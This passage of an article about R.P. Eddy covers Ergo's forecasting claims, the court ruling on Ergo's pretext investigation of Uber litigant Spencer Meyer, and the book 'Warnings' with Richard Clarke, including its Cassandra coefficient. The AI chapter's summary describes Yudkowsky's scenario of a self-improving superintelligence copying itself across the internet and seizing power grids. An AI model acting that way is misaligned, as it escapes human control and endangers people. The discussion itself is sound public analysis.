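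Ergo's forecasts are probabilities, so anyone with the full list could check them. About 70 percent of the events that Ergo gave a 70 percent chance should have happened. Ergo calls its method "rigorously tested" and its track record "proof positive", but it doesn't provide such a list on the pages where it makes these claims. It relies instead on anonymous praise, such as a portfolio manager's recollection that Ergo was right about Russia's invasion of Ukraine "when no one else was". This is an exaggeration, since the US government had publicly warned for weeks that an invasion was coming. Ergo may still have done better than most investors, many of whom did not believe the warnings.

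### The investigation of Spencer Meyer

On 16 December 2015 Spencer Meyer, a conservation researcher associated with Yale University, sued Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive. Meyer claimed that Kalanick had conspired with Uber's drivers to fix fares through the app's pricing algorithm. In *Meyer v. Kalanick* (Rakoff, 2016), the judge described what Uber and Ergo did next, drawing on their own emails and testimony.

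Uber's general counsel asked the same day whether the company could find out more about Meyer. The request went to Mat Henley, the director of investigations, who was told he could use anyone able to do the work well and "under the radar". On 17 December Henley wrote to two of Ergo's managing partners, Moneyhon and Todd Egeland, a former chief strategy officer of the CIA. They replied that they would be happy to help and did "quite a bit of this work for law firms".

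Henley then sent them Meyer's legal complaint. He asked whether Ergo could keep its description of the work general because of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents. The two companies also used encrypted email and Wickr, an app that automatically deletes messages, according to The Intercept's *Federal Judge Rips Uber Apart Over Dirt Digging Investigation* (2016).

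Egeland proposed to investigate Meyer's reputation, his relationship with his lawyer, Andrew Schmidt, and whether Schmidt was the real force behind the lawsuit. Egeland promised a report that "highlights all derogatories". Henley approved the proposal on 4 January 2016, and Egeland gave the job to an investigator, Miguel Santos-Neves.

Santos-Neves contacted 28 acquaintances and colleagues of Meyer and Schmidt. He used a pretext, a false account of who was asking and why, and changed it to suit the listener. He told Meyer's colleagues that he was profiling promising conservation researchers. He told someone who knew Schmidt that the project was about promising labour lawyers, and told Meyer's landlord that it was property research into how owners vet tenants. He interviewed eight people by phone and recorded the calls without telling them. When one said that the project seemed very mysterious,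 Santos-Neves compared it to headhunting, then asked whether Meyer had personal problems that might affect his reputation or had ever been in trouble with the law.

On 15 January Santos-Neves told Egeland that his sources all believed the conservation story and that this "cover" might protect them if he asked about the lawsuit. He also warned that asking could start rumours among Meyer's academic colleagues. Egeland told him to go back to one or two sources. On 19 January Egeland asked whether people had said enough negative things about Meyer to fill a text box.

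The report Ergo sent to Uber that day was almost entirely positive or neutral about Meyer, but it said he might be "particularly sensitive" to publicity that damaged his professional reputation, which could be used to put pressure on him.

By then some of the people Santos-Neves had called had alerted Meyer's lawyers. Kalanick's lawyer at first denied that his side was responsible, relying on what Uber's legal department had told him. Martin White, a lawyer in that department, later told the judge that he had been at Uber for about two months and had not known that it had a security department. The exchange is in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Appellee's Supplemental Appendix* (2016). Uber admitted on 19 February that it had hired Ergo. Kalanick's lawyer said that Kalanick had known nothing about it.

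### The ruling and Ergo's defence

The judge, Jed Rakoff, had to decide whether Uber and Ergo could keep their communications from Meyer. American courts usually protect material that a party prepares for a lawsuit, but not if it helps to carry out a crime or fraud. Uber had weakened its position by insisting that the investigation was a check on whether Meyer threatened the safety of Kalanick or other employees. If that was true, the material was unrelated to the lawsuit and had no protection. Rakoff did not believe this explanation and thought Uber more likely wanted personal information to intimidate Meyer and Schmidt or prejudice the court against them.

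On 25 July 2016, the judge in a civil case found that Ergo had engaged in "fraudulent and arguably criminal conduct". The finding was not a criminal conviction.

Ergo's lawyer had admitted the false pretences but offered several defences. One was that the pretext only got people talking, and that the conversation afterwards was honest. But recordings showed that Santos-Neves had repeated the false story on the phone. Ergo also argued that New York's civil fraud law requires a financial loss, and that nobody had lost money. Rakoff replied that neither the rule on protected documents nor the main federal fraud crimes require such a loss.

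A better argument came from earlier cases in which judges had accepted some deception by investigators. In one, investigators had posed as customers to see whether a company was misusing a trademark. Such deception can be justified, because a company is unlikely to cheat in front of someone who says they work for the other side's lawyers. But those investigators were testing how a business treated the public. Ergo did not claim to be looking for any wrongdoing by Meyer, and it deceived his friends and colleagues, who had no part in the dispute.

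Ergo also claimed that it had not meant to affect the lawsuit. Rakoff asked what else its staff could have thought the research was for, since they had a copy of the complaint and had advertised their work for law firms.

New York required a private investigator's licence for this work, and Ergo had none. Ergo called this an oversight by "a small company with limited resources", and also said it had not thought of its work as private investigation in the usual sense. The firm was about ten years old, which makes the first explanation less believable. Ergo said nobody else at the firm had known that Santos-Neves was recording calls. Some of the phone numbers were from Connecticut and New Hampshire, where everyone on a call must consent to being recorded, and Rakoff thought Santos-Neves had been reckless about the law.

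Rakoff also wrote that "the highest levels of Ergo leadership" had condoned the lies. His evidence was that Egeland had seen the email about the "cover" and testified that he had not found it a problem, and that Moneyhon had learned of the false pretences before the project ended. The opinion does not name Eddy or show that he knew about the assignment.

Egeland also testified that Ergo's analysts more generally misled sources about why they were contacting them. This makes it hard to treat the affair as one investigator's mistake. It leaves open how often analysts did this and how serious the lies were, since hiding a client's name is a much smaller deception than inventing a research project.

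With the agreement of both defendants, Rakoff barred Uber and Kalanick from using the material. He also barred them and Ergo from further deceptive or unlawful background investigations of people involved in the lawsuit, but did not restrict Ergo's other business. Uber paid Meyer's side an undisclosed sum for legal costs. The fare dispute went to arbitration, and in 2020 Rakoff refused Meyer's request to throw out the result, according to Justia's *Meyer v. Kalanick*.

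Ergo's lawyers did not immediately comment on the ruling, according to *A Judge Says Uber’s Background Check of a Lawsuit Rival Is ‘Arguably’ Criminal* (2016), a Reuters report in Fortune. The firm did not reply to The Intercept either. Neither report includes a statement from Eddy.

Ergo's website now has a section on its commitment to compliance, but it is undated and does not mention the case. Most of it concerns the reliability of sources and describes how Ergo chooses them, checks what they say and rates them afterwards. Ergo also promises there to comply with "terms and regulations". The section has no rule on what analysts must tell sources about who is asking and why.

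## Writing about catastrophes with Richard A. Clarke

Richard A. Clarke worked for the US government from 1973 to 2003. Under President George H.W. Bush, he took charge of the Counter-terrorism Security Group in 1992 and gained a place at the NSC, according to Oak Lawn Library Friends' short biography, *Richard A. Clarke*. Clinton kept him on and in 1998 made him national coordinator for security, infrastructure protection and counterterrorism. He was the first person to hold that post, according to the biographical note in his 1999 article, *Finding the Right Balance against Bioterrorism*.

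Clarke is best known for his warnings about al-Qaeda before September 2001. Yellin (2017), in *Cautioning Against Catastrophe*, introduced him to radio listeners as the official who had warned the White House in vain. Clarke is more modest in the opening pages of *Warnings*, where he names others who gave the same warning, including CIA director George Tenet. He concedes that none of them had what intelligence officers call tactical warning, which means knowing when, where and how an enemy will attack. They had only strategic warning, which means knowing what the enemy intends. Clarke blames the lack of tactical warning on senior CIA staff, who he says kept from the FBI and the White House that the hijackers were already in the country, a claim he admits is controversial.

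### How the book came about

Clarke and Eddy write in *Warnings* that they have known each other for more than two decades and have worked together inside and outside government. The book came out in May 2017, so they must have met by early 1997. That fits the usual dates for Eddy's NSC post, 1994 to 1996, when Clarke was also there. Their subjects overlapped too. Eddy reportedly handled disease and bioterrorism at the time, and Clarke recalled in his 1999 article that the White House had begun "almost 5 years ago" to study how terrorists and hostile states might attack the country indirectly, including with germs. They probably worked together at the NSC, but how they met and what they worked on there remain unknown.

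The idea for the book came from Eddy and Clarke's conversations, often "over a good single malt", about how the government could have avoided disasters such as the September 2001 attacks and the flooding of New Orleans. They noticed that the investigation after each disaster seemed to turn up an expert who had predicted it. They deny that Clarke's experience with al-Qaeda prompted their interest.

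It is unclear who proposed the book. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, an essay in the university magazine The Pennsylvania Gazette, Clarke wrote that the question "led me to examine" the pattern along with Eddy, but in a Big Think video he credited both of them with noticing it. According to Altucher's podcast notes, *Secrets in Life*, Eddy interviewed Harry Markopolos, the analyst who tried to expose the fraudster Bernard Madoff. There is no record of who wrote which chapters.

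### The Cassandra coefficient

Clarke and Eddy ask how to tell the few people who accurately predict disasters from the many cranks and mistaken experts. They call the accurate ones Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. An organisation has to hear such a warning, believe it and then act on it, and Clarke and Eddy think few manage all three.

The first half of the book covers seven past disasters: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, mining deaths in West Virginia, the rise of the Islamic State (ISIS), Madoff's fraud and the 2008 financial crisis. From these, Clarke and Eddy drew up a checklist, the Cassandra coefficient, which they apply in the second half to seven warnings current in 2017. The checklist has 24 factors in four groups: the person giving the warning, the decision makers, the predicted event and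 the critics. The user rates each group high, medium, low or absent, according to a review in The Washington Times (2017). The ratings depend on the user's judgement, as there is no formula for them.

The Madoff case shows how the checklist works. Madoff, an investment manager, confessed in December 2008 to a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, in which he paid existing clients with money from new ones. In late 1999, the Boston investment firm Rampart had asked its employee Markopolos to find out how Madoff made such steady profits. In *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme*, Markopolos writes that four hours of research proved mathematically that Madoff was a fraud. Eddy puts the time at 45 seconds, which may refer to how long Markopolos took to become suspicious.

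In another Big Think video, Clarke called the person giving the warning the most important factor. A Cassandra is a recognised expert who relies on data, has usually never predicted a disaster before and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. Markopolos fits this description well. He sent versions of his complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, in 2000, 2001 and 2005, according to ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*. The last version listed about 30 red flags, according to the SEC inspector general's 2009 Senate testimony, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*.

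One of the red flags was that Madoff claimed to hold more options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) than the market could supply. Employees of another firm worked through the same problem in emails that the SEC found in 2004. The exchanges did not have enough volume for Madoff's trades, and if he was trading privately, nobody could plausibly have taken the other side of such large deals.

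Clarke and Eddy look for decision makers who are busy with other plans, share responsibility with too many people or do not understand the evidence. All of this applied to the SEC to some degree. Its investigators were inexperienced. Two days before they questioned Madoff in May 2006, they called an official at another regulator with "extremely basic questions" about options, and he advised them to do more homework first. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* includes the exchange in its extracts from the inspector general's report. Earlier, two SEC teams had examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one of them.

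Clarke says Markopolos went to the SEC six times with formulas and charts that its lawyers could not follow. He may have confused the number, since Kotz counted six complaints from all sources and treated Markopolos's three versions as one of them. His explanation is also incomplete, because the SEC could have caught Madoff without any mathematics. When investigators questioned Madoff, he gave them his account number at the Depository Trust Company, which could have confirmed whether he was trading. He assumed they would call and he would be caught, but nobody called. An earlier team had asked a financial institution for records of his trades, learned that there were none for the period, and did not pursue the matter.

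Eddy puts more weight on personality than Kotz does, and says SEC staff dismissed Markopolos because they found him obnoxious. Kotz emphasised inexperience, poor planning and a narrow search for a different offence. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff's family had influenced the staff.

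People tend to dismiss a warning if the predicted event would be enormous, sounds absurd or has never happened before. This fits the Madoff case less well, because Ponzi schemes were familiar and in 1992 the SEC had suspected one of Madoff's associates of running one. The scale of the fraud was surprising, and so was the man behind it, who had served on SEC advisory committees.

The question about critics is whether they find errors in the evidence or simply reject the warning. The SEC's enforcement staff expressed disbelief almost at once, never showed that Markopolos's figures were wrong, and never properly investigated whether Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme.

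In *Book review*, an investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor applied the checklist to the same case, rating the person high, the decision makers moderate, and both the event and the critics low. The reviewer concluded that the book's advice would have given Markopolos's warning a fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy would no doubt score it differently, but if careful readers can disagree this much about one of the book's own examples, the score is not much of a guide to new cases.

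The coefficient also mixes whether a warning is right with whether people are likely to ignore it. Most of the factors concerning decision makers affect only how likely they are to ignore it. If a man tells a busy official with no expertise that aliens will land next year, the prediction is unprecedented and outlandish and the official will certainly ignore it, but none of this is a reason to think the man is right.

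### Disease and Covid-19

The chapter on pandemics is the closest to Eddy's earlier work. Its Cassandra is Laurie Garrett, the journalist who had also studied what HIV did to armies and states. Her book *The Coming Plague* appeared in 1994, the year Eddy reportedly joined the NSC. Eddy told Altucher that Garrett had recognised AIDS as contagious when she was a radio reporter in San Francisco, and had come up with a plan for health care and surveillance networks to stop it spreading. Surveillance networks were also the main idea behind the 1996 disease directive. Eddy said Garrett knew AIDS was contagious from the lesions on men's faces, but lesions alone could not have shown this, so his account must leave out some of her evidence.

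Eddy told another story from his NSC years in InsideHook's *‘Warnings’ Delivered by New Book* (2017). A stranger at a bar abroad asked him for asylum, said he was a biological weapons scientist and described frightening work in his country's laboratories. Eddy found him "super credible", but government specialists replied that the science did not yet allow what the man described. Eddy added that it has since become possible. If so, the specialists were right at the time, and Eddy's impression of the man was a poor guide to whether his claims were true. The story gives some support to the claim that Eddy dealt with germ weapons at the NSC, where InsideHook places him in the late 1990s, but it comes only from Eddy.

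When Covid-19 came, Eddy told Big Think that it was "the most foreseeable catastrophe I can think of". Ergo was running a COVID-19 Intelligence Forum. Asked why people distrusted public health advice, he blamed mental shortcuts that had suited a simpler world 100,000 years ago. He advised people who didn't understand a subject to find an expert, and said the expert would probably be a poor speaker. In May 2020 he and Garrett appeared together on a podcast from The Neighborhood Project (2020), which described him as "the architect" of Clinton's pandemic response framework, a larger role than the documents support.

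Garrett accepted the label Clarke and Eddy had given her. During a video call with the columnist Frank Bruni (2020), she held up a copy of *Warnings* and told him she was "a double Cassandra", for HIV and now for the coronavirus.

The pandemic showed that Clarke and Eddy had chosen an important subject. It is weaker evidence for their method, because many others had given the same warning. Big Think mentions a 2007 University of Hong Kong review of the risk from wet markets in southern China and a 2014 speech by President Obama. Garrett's warning was also strategic in Clarke's sense, meaning that she foresaw the kind of disaster but not its date. A prediction that a serious pandemic will occur at some point in the next few decades is likely to be right.

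Garrett said in the book that "you never get credit for correctly predicting an outbreak", because if the countermeasures work, critics conclude that the danger was exaggerated. For the same reason, a study of warnings that officials ignored will miss the warnings that worked.

### The chapter on artificial intelligence

The warning in the AI chapter comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer who coined the term "friendly AI". Clarke and Eddy interviewed him and summarised his case in a 2017 commentary for GeekWire, a technology news site. They described machine learning at the time as "still in its infancy".

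Yudkowsky feared superintelligence, an AI more intelligent than people. As Clarke and Eddy explain his argument, an AI that can rewrite its own program will get better at improving itself, and may soon be far beyond human understanding. Humans dominate other animals because they are smarter, so people would then survive only if the AI allowed it. Even without hating anyone, it could copy itself across the internet, take control of power grids and factories, and use people's atoms for something else. Safeguards would have to be in place before an AI could reprogram itself, and nobody knows when that will be. Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy it could be five, forty or sixty years away. He therefore wanted work on giving AI something like ethics to start at once, though he expected to fail.

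Clarke and Eddy applied the coefficient to this and other current warnings but endorsed none of them, leaving readers to judge. In the commentary, they only asked whether Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra, though they expected people to pursue superintelligence "relentlessly" whatever he said. Eddy sounded more worried in an interview with InsideHook, where he named superintelligence among the things that kept him up at night.

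Bayesian Investor thought the chapter covered Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well but found two mistakes. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement described above, within seventy years. Fewer than half did, and Clarke and Eddy may have confused it with AI that merely matches humans. They also described Yudkowsky's solution as a system of "checks and balances". These work in politics between institutions of roughly similar power, but would be of little use against something as far above humans as humans are above mice.

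Yudkowsky has continued to warn about AI, including in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares and which is the subject of Occam's Typewriter's *Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported in December 2026 that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, one of them still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none was law as of 4 December. In the terms of *Warnings*, Congress has heard a warning about AI and some members believe it, but Congress has not acted. The proposals do not show that Yudkowsky was right, since a legislator can want to block dangerous models without expecting human extinction.

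Eddy's current views on AI are unclear. A brief search found no public statements by him on the subject from 2023 to 2026, but it may have missed some.

### Reception

Joshua Sinai, a security analyst, gave *Warnings* its most favourable review, calling it "essential reading" in The Washington Times. Kirkus Reviews recommended the book more to policy specialists than to general readers, and complained that the story sometimes "bogs down in figures".

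Even Sinai had doubts about the chapter on ISIS. Its Cassandra is Robert Ford, a US ambassador to Syria who saw that a terrorist group might fill the vacuum there and urged Washington to arm the moderate opposition. Clarke and Eddy claim that this would have stopped ISIS from taking over the revolt. Sinai replied that the opposition was less secular than they suggested. Bayesian Investor similarly complained that the scientist in the climate chapter seemed to know much less about how society would cope with flooded cities than about why they might flood. The coefficient is designed to judge only the warning, and someone who is right about a danger can still propose the wrong remedy.

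Garber's (2017) review for the defence journal *PRISM*, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, was respectful but more critical. Clarke and Eddy propose a National Warning Office in the White House, with a small staff and a deliberately vague mandate to look for disasters that no department is working on. Garber pointed out that federal agencies already employ underfunded experts on most of the dangers in the book. He also found no advice on how to weigh an asteroid or a pandemic against Russia or China, which was surprising from two former NSC officials. Without such advice, a warning office could identify more dangers but not help a president choose between them.

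Bayesian Investor mainly objected that Clarke and Eddy chose good warnings to investigate but did not show how they did it. One of their Cassandras, Meredith Whitney, was a bank analyst who foresaw trouble at Citigroup before the 2008 crisis. The reviewer, who picks investments for a living, wrote that thousands of similarly competent people issue warnings about particular companies, and that their good warnings look much like their bad ones. The reviewer applied the checklist to other warnings and got only "a firm 'maybe'".

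### The problem of hindsight

The seven historical cases are all warnings that came true, so readers cannot learn from them how often people with the same traits are wrong. Suppose 100 experts each predict a disaster and five are right. All five are stubborn and rely on data, but the same is true of 60 of the 95 who are wrong. An expert with these traits then has a 5 in 65 chance of being right, or about 8 percent, compared with 5 percent for the whole group.

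A reader of The Pennsylvania Gazette made a related point in a comment on Clarke's essay. He wrote that if he started a blog for every major city and predicted a severe downturn in each, he would be right about a few but still deserve no attention.

Clarke and Eddy partly answer this by excluding people who predict disasters all the time and are occasionally right. That would rule out the reader with his many blogs, but not a thousand experts who make one prediction each. They also discuss some failed warnings, such as the fear that computers would crash in the year 2000, but Bayesian Investor found this discussion brief and could not tell how the checklist would help avoid such mistakes.

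Their other safeguard is to see whether critics can fault the evidence. Clarke told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that genuine Cassandras invite experts to prove them wrong, according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. The test is sensible, but Clarke applies it too generously to James Hansen, a climate scientist who expects the sea to rise much faster than the UN's climate panel does. Clarke reports that Hansen's critics never call his data wrong and accuse him only of "leaps of faith". Hansen replied that a proper experiment would require him to melt Greenland. The critics' objection is a real one, though, because good data can still be too limited to support a conclusion.

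The best defence of the book is that a second look often takes little effort. Eddy asked readers to imagine preventing a disaster "because one person asked one more question". In Madoff's case, the SEC could have asked that question in a phone call, and it would have been worth asking even if nine out of ten such tips were false. Acting on Hansen's warning would be far more expensive. Clarke told his audience that the sea could rise by six to nine metres by 2050 or 2075, and he estimated that protecting American coastal cities would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is too much to spend just because a scientist has the right personality.

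### The Cassandra Award

Clarke and Eddy launched an annual Cassandra Award with the book and asked the public to nominate candidates at FindCassandra.com. The first prize was to be at least $10,000 according to InsideHook, and up to $10,000 according to Altucher. Searches found no record of a winner or of a foundation behind the award. A published list of nominees would have been useful, because people would have chosen them before anyone knew whether their warnings were right.
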